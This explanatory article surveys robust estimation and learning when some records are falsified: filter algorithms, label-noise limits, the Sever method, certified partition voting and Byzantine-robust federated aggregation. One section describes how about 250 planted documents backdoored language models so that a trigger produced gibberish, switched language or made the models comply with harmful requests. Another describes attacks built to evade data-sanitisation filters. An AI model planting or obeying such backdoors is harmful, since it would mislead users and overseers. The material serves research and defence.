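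The formula doesn't contain the number of records, so more data can't lower the limit. Kamath calls this part of the error the "cost of contamination". The other part, sampling error, does shrink with more data. With 100,000 reporters, the median's sampling error is about 0.004, and an ordinary 95% margin of error would be about ±0.008, which is about eighteen times too narrow to cover an error of 0.14. Statisticians have studied such margins much less than the estimates themselves, according to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026).

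### Many numbers per record

Suppose each record has 10,000 coordinates, as a genetic profile might, and that among honest reporters each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The learner could take the median of each coordinate separately. At ε = 0.1, each median may be off by 0.14, and if all of them are, the estimate is √(10,000 × 0.14²) = 14 away from the true mean. The estimate of some weighted combination of the coordinates is then off by 14 of that combination's standard deviations.

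The liars can cause all these errors at once with records that are one standard deviation too high in every coordinate. Simple checks don't catch them. On any one coordinate, about one honest record in six is at least that high. Each false record is √10,000 = 100 away from the true mean, but nearly all honest records are also between 98 and 102 away, because small deviations in 10,000 coordinates add up. A rule that removes distant records will miss the false ones, and the ordinary mean of what remains is off by 0.1 in each coordinate, which puts it 10 away from the true mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, has the same weakness. In d dimensions, the error of all three methods can be of order ε√d.

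Yet a learner who knew which sum to compute would find every liar at once. If the learner adds up each record's 10,000 coordinates and divides by 100, the honest results vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the false ones are 100 higher. But the liars could have chosen to raise or lower each coordinate, which gives 2^10,000 possible patterns, too many to check one by one.

The statistician John Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account. A point's depth is the smallest share of the records that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Robustness Meets Algorithms* that they knew of no moderately sized dataset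 with more than six dimensions on which anyone had computed it. In 1997, Huber complained that the available robust methods seemed unusable on a table of 2,000 records by 50 measurements. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with it.

### The filter algorithm

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) gave the first fast algorithms whose error doesn't depend on the dimension. The faster of its two approaches is called the filter. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published a fast method in 2016, with an error that grows very slowly with the dimension.

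It works because liars can't move the mean far without inflating the variance. Suppose a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ in some direction. Since they are only a share ε of the data, these records must lie δ/ε out on average in that direction, and their squared distances add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. In the example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 10, so the false records add about 1,000 to a variance that should be 1. (The figure is nearer 900 if the learner measures from the sample mean, which has itself moved.)

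False records that lie in different directions from the true mean leave no such trace, but they also have little effect on the estimate. In a million records, 100,000 false ones at a distance of 100 in random directions would move the mean by only about 0.03. The learner therefore needs to identify only the false records that together shift the mean in a common direction.

Finding the direction they pull in doesn't require trying all the possibilities. The covariance matrix is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Standard linear algebra quickly extracts from it the direction in which the data vary most, known as the top eigenvector. The filter then works as follows:

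1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining records.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would show (here 1, plus an allowance of order ε log(1/ε)), stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each record by its distance from the centre along that direction.
5. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more records than honest data would supply, remove every record beyond it, and go back to step 1.

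In the example, step 2 finds the direction that corresponds to the sum of all the coordinates. Along this direction, the false records are about 90 from the sample mean and the honest ones are about 10 from it. Any cutoff distance between 20 and 80 removes all the false records and no honest ones. The variance then drops to about 1, and the filter stops.

False and honest records usually overlap more than this, and the filter then removes some of both. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse for normal data, fewer than a third of the records removed in any round are honest, so the whole run removes fewer than half as many honest records as false ones. The process must end because each round removes at least one record. Randomised versions have typically ended after a few rounds on real datasets.

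Stopping is safe even if many false records remain. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the greatest variance is at most 1 + λ, the mean of the remaining records is within a constant times (ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(ελ)) of the true mean, whatever values the remaining false records have.

### How close the filter comes to the limit

For honest data that follow a normal distribution with known covariance, the error of the best filters is with high probability at most a constant times

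√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε).

The first term is the sampling error that would remain even if everyone were honest. The second is the error due to contamination, which doesn't depend on d. The table compares the methods at ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, assuming plenty of data and omitting constants.

| Method | Cost of contamination | Size here | Fast to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after removing distant records | ε√d | 10 | Yes |
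| Median of each coordinate | ε√d | 10 | Yes |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.1 | No |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | Yes |

The best possible error is of order ε, so the filter's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε). This factor is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

The loss comes from adversaries who can delete honest records. If adversaries can only add records, a tenth of the data can move the mean by about 0.1 in some direction before the variance in that direction exceeds 1. If they can instead replace the most extreme 5% of honest records at each end, the remaining honest records contribute only 0.56 to the variance. False records placed about 2.2 from the honest mean then bring the variance back to exactly 1, so it looks normal even though the mean has moved by 0.22.

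A more elaborate filter achieves an error of order ε against additive contamination. Against adaptive contamination, Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on ε√log(1/ε). The evidence is a proof that covers only statistical query algorithms, though these are a broad class.

The filter's guarantee also requires on the order of d/ε² records, which is a million in this example. With 10,000 honest records and no false ones, the greatest variance would be about 4 by chance, and the filter might wrongly treat this as evidence of false records. Anderson (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested robust methods on samples too small for their guarantees. Several still beat the plain mean on normal data with known covariance. With some modifications, they typically had about the same error as the mean of the honest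 records alone. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the corruptions that Anderson tried.

### Experiments on synthetic and genetic data

The original algorithm was too cautious to be useful. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018, first presented in 2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues report that a direct implementation often removed no false records. To fix this, they measured distances along the suspicious direction from the median rather than the mean, and adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the records.

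In the main test, a tenth of the records were false, and the data had 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 records per dimension. The false records were chosen so that no check on individual points would obviously catch them. Error grew with the dimension for the plain mean, removal of distant points, the geometric median and a method based on random subsets. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the honest records alone, which would be about 0.03 at this sample size.

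This error is much smaller than the theory guarantees because the false records weren't the worst possible. They were extreme enough in some direction for the filter to find them. An adversary who used the two-population construction at ε = 0.1 could force an error of at least 0.14 on any method. The near-zero error shows that the filter works well against lies of this kind, but the theorem is still the guide to what a well-informed liar could do.

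The team also estimated covariance matrices, with 5% false records and up to 100 dimensions. For this task, the filter has to check for excess variance in products of coordinates. In the higher dimensions, its error was about 0.0001 higher than the error from using the honest records alone. For the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.

The test on real data used genetic profiles of 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. An earlier study had found that plotting such profiles along their two directions of greatest variance roughly reproduces a map of Europe. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added a small share of false profiles, the map became unrecognisable, and removing distant points didn't bring it back. The filter largely restored it. (They judged this by eye, since there is no correct answer to measure against.)

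But the filter also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. Removing real people may be acceptable for drawing a map, but it's a serious drawback when the records are opinions. If a tenth of honest reporters share a taste that differs from everyone else's in many coordinates at once, they inflate the variance as coordinated false reports would, and the filter will remove them.

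### What the proof assumes about liars and honest reporters

The proof allows the liars as much knowledge and power as the worst-case models described earlier. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the true mean, all the honest records and the learner's method, and who may change fewer than half of the records in any way.

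The proof assumes much more about the honest data, namely that the records are independent draws from one population and that the learner knows something about how that population varies. The less the learner knows about this variation, the larger the error. The table gives the error in units of the honest data's standard deviation, with constants omitted.

| What the learner knows about honest data | Cost of contamination | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
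|---|---|---|---|
| Known covariance, extremes as rare as in normal data | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Only an upper bound on the variance | √ε | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A bound on fourth moments limits extreme values but allows them to be more common than in normally distributed data. Fast algorithms achieve all three rates, and no method can improve on any of them by more than a constant factor without more information.

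A simple example explains the last row. Suppose 1% of honest patients need treatment that costs £1 million and the rest need none, so the mean cost is £10,000 and the standard deviation is about £100,000. Liars who can replace 1% of the records can change every £1 million to zero. The learner then sees only zeros and can't tell this population from one in which nobody needs treatment. The two populations' means differ by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is √ε for ε = 0.01. Without a bound on the variance, the rare costs could be arbitrarily large, and so could the error.

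The honest records must also be in the majority. The proofs for fast algorithms require more than a bare majority, since they hold only when ε, the fraction of false records, is below some constant. For the original filter, that constant was very small.

The filter takes ε as an input because its stopping rule depends on it. Kamath notes that not knowing ε exactly matters little for what is achievable. But the size of the guaranteed error still depends on the true ε, so a learner needs a defensible value for ε to calculate it.

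### Small changes to every record

All these guarantees assume that the honest records are exactly right. But a few firms might invent their emissions figures while most of the others alter theirs slightly. The fraction of false records, ε, is then close to 1, and the guarantees no longer apply, even if the alterations are tiny. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) recommends different measures for the two problems. Total variation distance suits arbitrary changes to a few records, because it depends on how many records change and not on how far they move. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far they move, so it suits small changes to all of them.

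An estimator that resists small changes to many records may be weak against large changes to a few. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, studied an attacker who can alter every record but only by a limited total amount. They found that the estimator least sensitive to this attacker copes badly with outliers, and they designed compromises between the two goals. The median withstands outliers but is sensitive to small changes. If the records change by 0.01 on average, the mean can move by at most 0.01, but the median can move by 0.22, because the attacker only has to shift the 9% of records just above the middle by an average of about 0.11. A trimmed mean that discards a tenth of the records at each end moves by at most 0.0125 and also withstands outliers.

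When data has many dimensions, an exact equivalent of the trimmed mean takes too long to compute. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) gave a fast method for data with both kinds of corruption, but its error was larger than necessary when the honest data was well-behaved. They suspected that no fast algorithm could reach the best possible error.

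Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, proved otherwise. In their model, the adversary first shifts every record, subject to the limit that the average shift in any one direction is at most ρ (rho), and then replaces a share ε of the records with anything. This limit allows more than it seems to. With ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 coordinates, each record can move a total distance of about 5. Even so, existing filters achieve an error of order

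ε√log(1/ε) + ρ,

plus the usual sampling error, and the learner only has to raise one tolerance setting to allow for ρ. This is surprising, because small shifts can greatly increase the variance of the honest records, and the filter treats high variance as a sign of lying. Pittas and Pensia showed that a large subset of the shifted records always keeps a normal variance, which is all the filter needs.

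The ρ in the error is unavoidable. If every firm understates its emissions by the same amount, no calculation on the reports alone can distinguish these reports from honest ones from a slightly cleaner industry.

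## Training a predictor on partly false records

Training relies on averages, so a filter that protects an average also helps protect a predictor. But a predictor gives a separate answer for each input, so liars can either try to make it wrong more often overall or change only a few answers that matter to them. A defence that keeps the average error low may do nothing to protect those few answers.

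### The lowest average error a learner can guarantee

Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled photographs of skin marks, and 100 of the records are false. One kind of mark makes up 100 of the 900 honest records. This mark is benign under rule A and malignant under rule B, and the two rules agree about every other mark. If rule A is true, the 100 honest records of the mark are labelled "benign", and dishonest suppliers can submit 100 records of the same mark labelled "malignant". If rule B is true, they can do the reverse. The learner receives the same 1,000 records either way, so no training method can determine which rule is true. A predictor that always gives the same answer for this mark will be wrong on a ninth of honest cases, or 11.1%, under one of the two rules.

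Kearns and Li proved this limit for almost any class of rules, using Valiant's model, in which each record is false with a fixed probability ε. The liars can cancel out the honest records of a disputed input if its share e of the honest data satisfies (1 − ε)e = ε. The error that a learner cannot rule out is therefore

ε / (1 − ε).

This limit is about 1% at ε = 0.01, 11.1% at ε = 0.1 and 25% at ε = 0.2, however much data the learner collects. A learner who picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records can get as close to the limit as the amount of data allows.

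The limit applies only to predictors with fixed answers. A predictor that flips a coin whenever it meets the disputed mark is wrong half the time on a ninth of cases, an error of 5.6% whichever rule is true. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also cover predictors that answer at random, but the coin-flipping predictor is a counterexample for this limit. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), Blanc proved that a learner can bring its error arbitrarily close to half the old limit for any class of rules learnable from honest data, and that no learner can do better. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), states the limit in a form that works out to the same 5.6%. Before Blanc's result, the best method that worked with a reasonable amount of data had an error of six sevenths of the old limit, or 9.5%.

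Blanc's predictor answers each time by picking at random from a mixture of majority votes, each taken among at most seven rules from the class. Mixing single rules isn't enough to reach the optimum. If the disputed cases are many different inputs rather than one that keeps recurring, the learner can choose each answer at random in advance and keep it fixed, without drawing a new one each time. This gives almost the same average error, but the answer for a patient with the disputed mark is still only a guess.

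Liars do more harm when they can choose which honest records disappear. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee at ε = 0.1, from Blanc's results and the earlier ones he cites.

| What the liars can do | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit any false records, while chance decides which honest ones they replace | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose which records to replace, and replace them with anything | 20% | 15% |
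| Choose which labels to flip | 20% | 10% |

The 20% arises when two rules disagree on a fifth of the inputs and the liars flip half the labels there. That uses up their tenth of the records and leaves the labels on the disputed inputs evenly split between the two rules. In the second row, a learner who also has a large, trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs can lower the 15% to 10%.

Many learning algorithms need an upper bound on the rate of false labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows how to estimate one from data when chance alone flips the labels. The lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the records is then close to the rate of false labels, but when suppliers lie deliberately it is only a lower bound on that rate, because false records can agree with a wrong rule.

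Learning tolerates a much lower rate of false records when the data contain only one kind of answer. An insurer might, for instance, have a file of confirmed frauds but none of confirmed honest claims. Kearns and Li studied rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present". With 50 yes-or-no features and only positive examples, a learner who wants an error below 10% on both kinds of case can tolerate a false rate of at most 0.1/49, or about 0.2%. With both kinds of example, the general limit for fixed answers would allow about 9%.

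Reaching these limits can also take too long. Both the simple method and Blanc's must find the rule that best fits a set of records, and for some classes of rules nobody knows a fast way to do this. Diochnos gives the difficult case of rules that require several features to be present. In practice, training usually adjusts the numerical parameters of a formula instead, and this kind of training has different defences.

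### Fitting a linear formula

In linear regression, the learner predicts a number y, such as a house price, from a list of measurements x. The assumed relationship is

y = w · x + noise,

where w is a list of weights to be estimated. A single false record with extreme measurements can swing the fitted weights a long way.

Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced this problem to estimating an average. Suppose the honest measurements are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. With one measurement, the noise averages out, so the average of y times x is w times the average of x². The average of x² is 1, so the result is w. With many measurements, the same holds for each weight. The learner can therefore compute y times x for every record and apply the filter algorithm to the results.

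Running the procedure once gives an error of order ε log(1/ε) × √(σ² + |w|²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and |w| is the length of the list of weights. With ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and |w| = 10, that is about 2.3, ignoring constants. Most of this error comes from the size of the weights, not the noise. The learner can then subtract the first estimate's predictions from y and run the procedure again on what remains, which is much smaller. A refined version reduces the error to order σε log(1/ε), or about 0.23, and no method can do better than order σε.

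The guarantee depends on the learner knowing how honest measurements vary together. Without this knowledge, about d/ε² records would still be enough in principle for d measurements, but the fast method needs about d²/ε². With 1,000 measurements and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million records instead of 100,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no fast statistical query algorithm can avoid this increase without a larger error.

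### Filtering records by their gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to many kinds of training. The method uses each record's gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that record would change if the learner adjusted each parameter slightly. In linear regression, the gradient is the record's measurements multiplied by the prediction error. Ordinary training stops when the gradients of all the records average to about zero, so that no small adjustment helps overall.

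Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are false and training has stopped at a bad set of parameters. The 900 honest gradients then have some average g that isn't zero, since a better fit to the honest records exists nearby. The false gradients must cancel them out, so they average −9g. Along the direction of g, the variance of all the gradients is at least

0.9 × g² + 0.1 × (9g)² = 9g².

If that variance is no larger than honest data would produce, g must be small, and the parameters are close to a point where the honest records alone would also have stopped the training. Sever uses this as follows:

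1. Train in the usual way on the remaining records.
2. Compute each record's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. If the variance in that direction is normal, stop. Otherwise, remove some of the records that lie furthest out along it and go back to step 1.

The same calculation for general ε shows that the honest gradient left over when Sever stops is at most of order σ√ε, where σ now measures how much honest gradients vary. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For convex problems, where all points at which training settles are equally good, a small leftover gradient means the model is nearly as good as the best one. For a neural network, it means only that small adjustments wouldn't help much, and the model could still be poor.

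The proofs can require far more data than anyone has. For linear regression with d measurements, the stated guarantee needs around d⁵/ε² records. With the 410 measurements in the team's drug-discovery dataset and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁵ records, but the dataset had 3,084 for training. The evidence for Sever on such data therefore comes from experiments.

One experiment trained a spam filter on 4,137 Enron emails. With no false records, the error was 3%. With 1% false records, Sever's error under the worst attack tried was 7.3%, while the alternatives' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Sever's mean squared error on the drug data with 10% false records was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 with no false records. Most of the alternatives did worse on the drug data than no defence, because they mainly removed honest records.

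At 3% false records, Sever's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks the team examined succeeded. Some false records were correctly classified at first, so their gradients were zero and the filter had nothing to detect. They did damage only after the filter had removed the others. The team had run two rounds of removal, and a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. But these attacks had succeeded against two rounds, so the result doesn't show how well three rounds would work against an attacker who expected three.

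Sever also assumes that honest gradients don't vary too much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions. Sever may then remove honest people with unusual answers, as the filter could when it estimated an average.

### Why a low average error does not protect single answers

Targeted falsification can change a predictor's answers in a few chosen cases while its overall accuracy still looks normal. A spam filter with a 1% error rate misclassifies 10,000 of every million emails, and someone who wants mail from one address to reach people's inboxes needs only a few of those errors. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants a recommendation system to favour its own product or harm a particular competitor.

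A few false records can be enough to change a prediction. If a predictor gives each input the majority label of the five most similar records, three false records can decide its answer on one input, whether the dataset contains a thousand records or a million. Balcan and colleagues cite experiments in which targeted attacks worked even though the attacker added only correctly labelled records, so checking every label would have found no errors.

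*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that when liars know which input they are targeting, the lowest extra error a learner can guarantee is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of false records, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that the same share of false records can add to the average error of a predictor with fixed answers. The learner must use randomness to achieve this guarantee, because a small share of false records can force an error close to 100% on a learner that doesn't. The guarantee holds even if the liars can see the learner's random choices.

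### Planted documents in language models

A language model is a predictor of text, and much of its training data comes from public websites that anyone may be able to edit. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this data. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more false documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of false documents mattered much more than the percentage.

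Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is high for improbable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

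For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This is consistent with the limit on average error, which is negligible at such a small ε. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can fail every time it appears and lose practically no average accuracy. The trigger's rarity probably also partly explains why the number of false examples matters more than their share. Extra clean text adds hardly any examples of what should follow the trigger, so it does little to outweigh the false ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number also matters more because larger models can learn a pattern from fewer examples.

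They found similar results in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the trigger made it switch from English to German. In others, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), and the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of false examples needed to produce this behavior.

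The main result is still narrow. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or test models larger than 13 billion parameters. Most importantly, they didn't put the models trained from scratch through the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, so their work doesn't show that the backdoor would reach users. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the false documents had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive the later stages as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors did survive them, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters and with less training data than is usual for the larger of those models.

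### Certifying an answer by partition voting

Some methods can guarantee that a limited number of false records did not change a particular answer. Balcan and colleagues describe one that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021. The learner divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote of their predictions. Each false record is in only one part, so it can spoil at most one model.

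If 100 models vote 70 to 30, each spoiled model can move one vote from the majority to the minority, which reduces the lead by two. After 19 false records, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so the answer doesn't change. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, f false records can't change the answer if the lead is greater than 2f.

The learner must assign each record to a part without regard to the other records, or one false record could change where all the others go. If the assignment depends on the record's contents, replacing an honest record with a false one can disturb two parts, so a 70 to 30 vote is safe from only nine replacements. The learner can also put all of a person's records in the same part, so that the guarantee covers 19 people who add false records, however many each one submits, provided that each has only one account.

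This protection covers a small share of the data. If each of the 100 models trains on 1,000 records, 19 false records are 0.019% of the total. Protecting the answer against 250 false records requires a lead of more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. If they typically split 70 to 30, it takes more than 1,250 models.

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting them into 501 parts leaves about 519 million tokens for each. At their usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about one five-hundredth the size of the original. The total amount of training doesn't have to rise, but the learner ends up with hundreds of weak models and has to run all of them for every answer. Voting is also awkward for free text, because 501 models will rarely write the same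 paragraph. Splitting the data and voting works much better for a spam filter trained on millions of emails.

A large lead doesn't show that the answer is right. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner that always answers "no" has perfectly stable answers, since no number of false records can change them.

### Answers with a tolerated corruption level

Balcan and colleagues designed robustly-reliable learners, which give an answer and a tolerated corruption level for each input. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class the learner is considering and the share of false records is no higher than that level. This holds even if dishonest suppliers chose every false record to cause an error on that one input.

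Suppose the learner has 1,000 records of skin marks and wants to classify a new one. It first searches the rules that classify the mark as benign for the one that contradicts the fewest records, and finds one that contradicts 20. The same search among the rules that classify it as malignant finds one that contradicts 130. If the mark is malignant, at least 130 of the records must be false, because the true rule contradicts only false records. So the learner can answer "benign" with a tolerated level of 0.129. Someone with good reason to think that ε is below 0.08 can rely on this answer. If the best malignant rule had contradicted only 35 records, the tolerated level would have been 0.034, which is too low for that person to rely on the answer.

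No learner can do better than this. If two rules give different answers for an input and each contradicts no more records than the attacker could have falsified, either rule could be the true one. Balcan and colleagues proved that their learner can certify an answer for exactly the inputs that the attacker can't successfully target.

Liars can still lower the tolerated level, so the learner has to leave more cases to a human. The liars can also choose which cases. A seller who can't get a fake review classified as genuine might still get a competitor's honest reviews held back for checking.

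The guarantee also depends heavily on the class of rules. If the class leaves out the true rule, a certified answer can be wrong. If the class is very flexible, the learner can't certify much. For example, a neural network large enough to fit any set of labels can usually fit the same training records with either answer for a new input, so the tolerated level is zero or close to it. The method therefore suits simple rules with a good scientific basis. Balcan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for linear rules on well-behaved data, but for other classes the learner has to find best-fitting rules, which can be slow.

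The method also extends to cases where no rule in the class is perfect even on honest data. Liars can then cause the method to certify a wrong prediction, but only on inputs where every low-error rule would make the same mistake.

### Testing defences against liars who adapt

Most systems in use don't have a certificate for each answer, and their owners often rely on filters that remove suspicious records before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic filters. The first removed records far from their class average, the second measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages, and the third removed records far from their nearest neighbours. The fourth removed records that an initial model fitted badly, and the fifth removed records that didn't follow the data's main patterns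 of variation.

These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. They then designed attacks to evade the same filters, and 3% of false records was enough to raise the error of the Enron spam filter from 3% to 24%. On a set of IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. A company that had tested only the existing attacks would have wrongly concluded that its data were safe.

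The attacks also undermined two common assumptions. Harmful records don't always stand out by fitting the finished model badly, because a model that has learned from them may fit them well. Penalising large parameters to limit each record's influence doesn't always help either. It sometimes made the damage worse, because the model became less able to fit the few false records without changing its other answers.

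In the experiments, the attacker knew the honest training data, the test data and the training procedure, and no human looked at the records. A real falsifier will usually know less and do less harm. But a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, so it makes sense to test it against a well-informed attacker first and then measure how much protection secrecy adds.

A sound test lets the attacker see the finished defence and design the false records against it. If the developers then change the defence, they need new attacks designed against the changed version. Sever's third round of filtering still needed this kind of test. Developers should also report the worst result over many attacks. Sever kept the error below about 7% in 42 of 48 attacks at 3% contamination, and an average over all 48 would have hidden the six that pushed the error higher.

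A test of a defence has to measure the harm that a falsifier might want to cause. Average accuracy would not have revealed the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' models, which behaved normally on text without the trigger. Developers also need to check inputs that a falsifier might target, and to vary both the number of false records and their share of the data. They should also count how many honest records the defence removes and record who supplied them.

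Every setting in the defence should be chosen using data that the liars could have corrupted, because a real learner wouldn't have clean data. In both the Sever experiments and those of Koh and colleagues, the researchers used clean data to choose the penalty on large parameters. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this.

An attack only shows that a defence can fail at least that badly. Koh and colleagues' attack had almost no effect on one of their datasets, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, which could have meant that the attack was too weak. But earlier work had proved that no attack with so few false records could do much damage there if the learner used both of the filters based on class averages. When Koh and colleagues removed the filter that measures distance along the line between the averages, 1% false records raised the error to 4%.

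## Combining updates from participants who train on their own data

Sometimes the learner can't collect the records. Privacy law may stop hospitals from sharing patient files, and phone owners may not want to hand over their messages. In federated training, participants keep their data and help a central server train one model. The server sends everyone the current model. Each participant uses their own records to compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter, and sends it back as an update. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, adjusts the model and starts another round.

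The server never sees participants' records, so it can't filter them. It receives one update, a list of numbers, from each participant in each round, and the corrupted fraction ε is now the share of participants who lie. A participant who controls the software can send any update. (Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about treacherous generals.) A participant who can't alter the software can still feed it false labels, from which it correctly computes an update. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users of a secure email system who mark spam as legitimate.

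### The trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose four honest participants send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for one parameter. The server should use their mean, 1.5. If a fifth participant sends −10, the mean of all five is −0.8 and the model moves in the wrong direction. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that a single liar who knows the other updates can make any weighted average equal any value they choose. In this example, a liar who wants the mean to be U sends 5U − 6.

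For each parameter separately, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest fraction β of the updates and averages the rest. With β at one fifth, it drops −10 and 3.0, and the remaining values average 1.0.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a guarantee for this rule when n participants each hold m records from the same population. It requires β to be at least ε and less than one half, so honest participants must be in the majority and the server needs an upper bound on ε. For well-behaved convex problems, the error is then of order

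(1/√m) × (ε + 1/√n),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. No method can improve on this dependence on ε, m and n. With 100 participants, of whom 10 lie, and 400 records each, the formula gives 0.01. With 40,000 records each, it gives 0.001. More data reduces the harm from lies here because each honest update is an average over m records. As m grows, the honest updates move closer together, and a false update has to stay close to them or the server will trim it.

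Like that of other coordinate-wise methods, the trimmed mean's error grows with the number of parameters d. It can be of order √(εd) if the learner knows only a bound on the variance, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With n participants and at most f liars, it works as follows:

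1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. Use the update with the smallest total and ignore the others.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update has two neighbours. The update 1.0 has the smallest total, 0.02, so Krum also returns 1.0. Krum must count only near neighbours because two liars could cooperate if the server instead chose the update closest to all the others. One would send a remote update that shifted the overall average, and the other would send exactly that average and be chosen.

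Krum guarantees that the update it selects points, on average, in a direction that reduces the model's error. With n participants, up to f of them lying, the guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, slightly more than an honest majority. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. The limit on variation is demanding. For 100 participants and 10 liars, the formula in the proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Participants can reduce that distance by averaging over more records, but the limit tightens as training converges because the gradient shrinks.

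Krum keeps only one update, so engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The paper's bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum.

### Why unlike honest data sets an error floor

These guarantees rely on honest updates being similar. The hospital that sent 3.0 may have been honest and treated an unusual group of patients, but both rules ignored its update.

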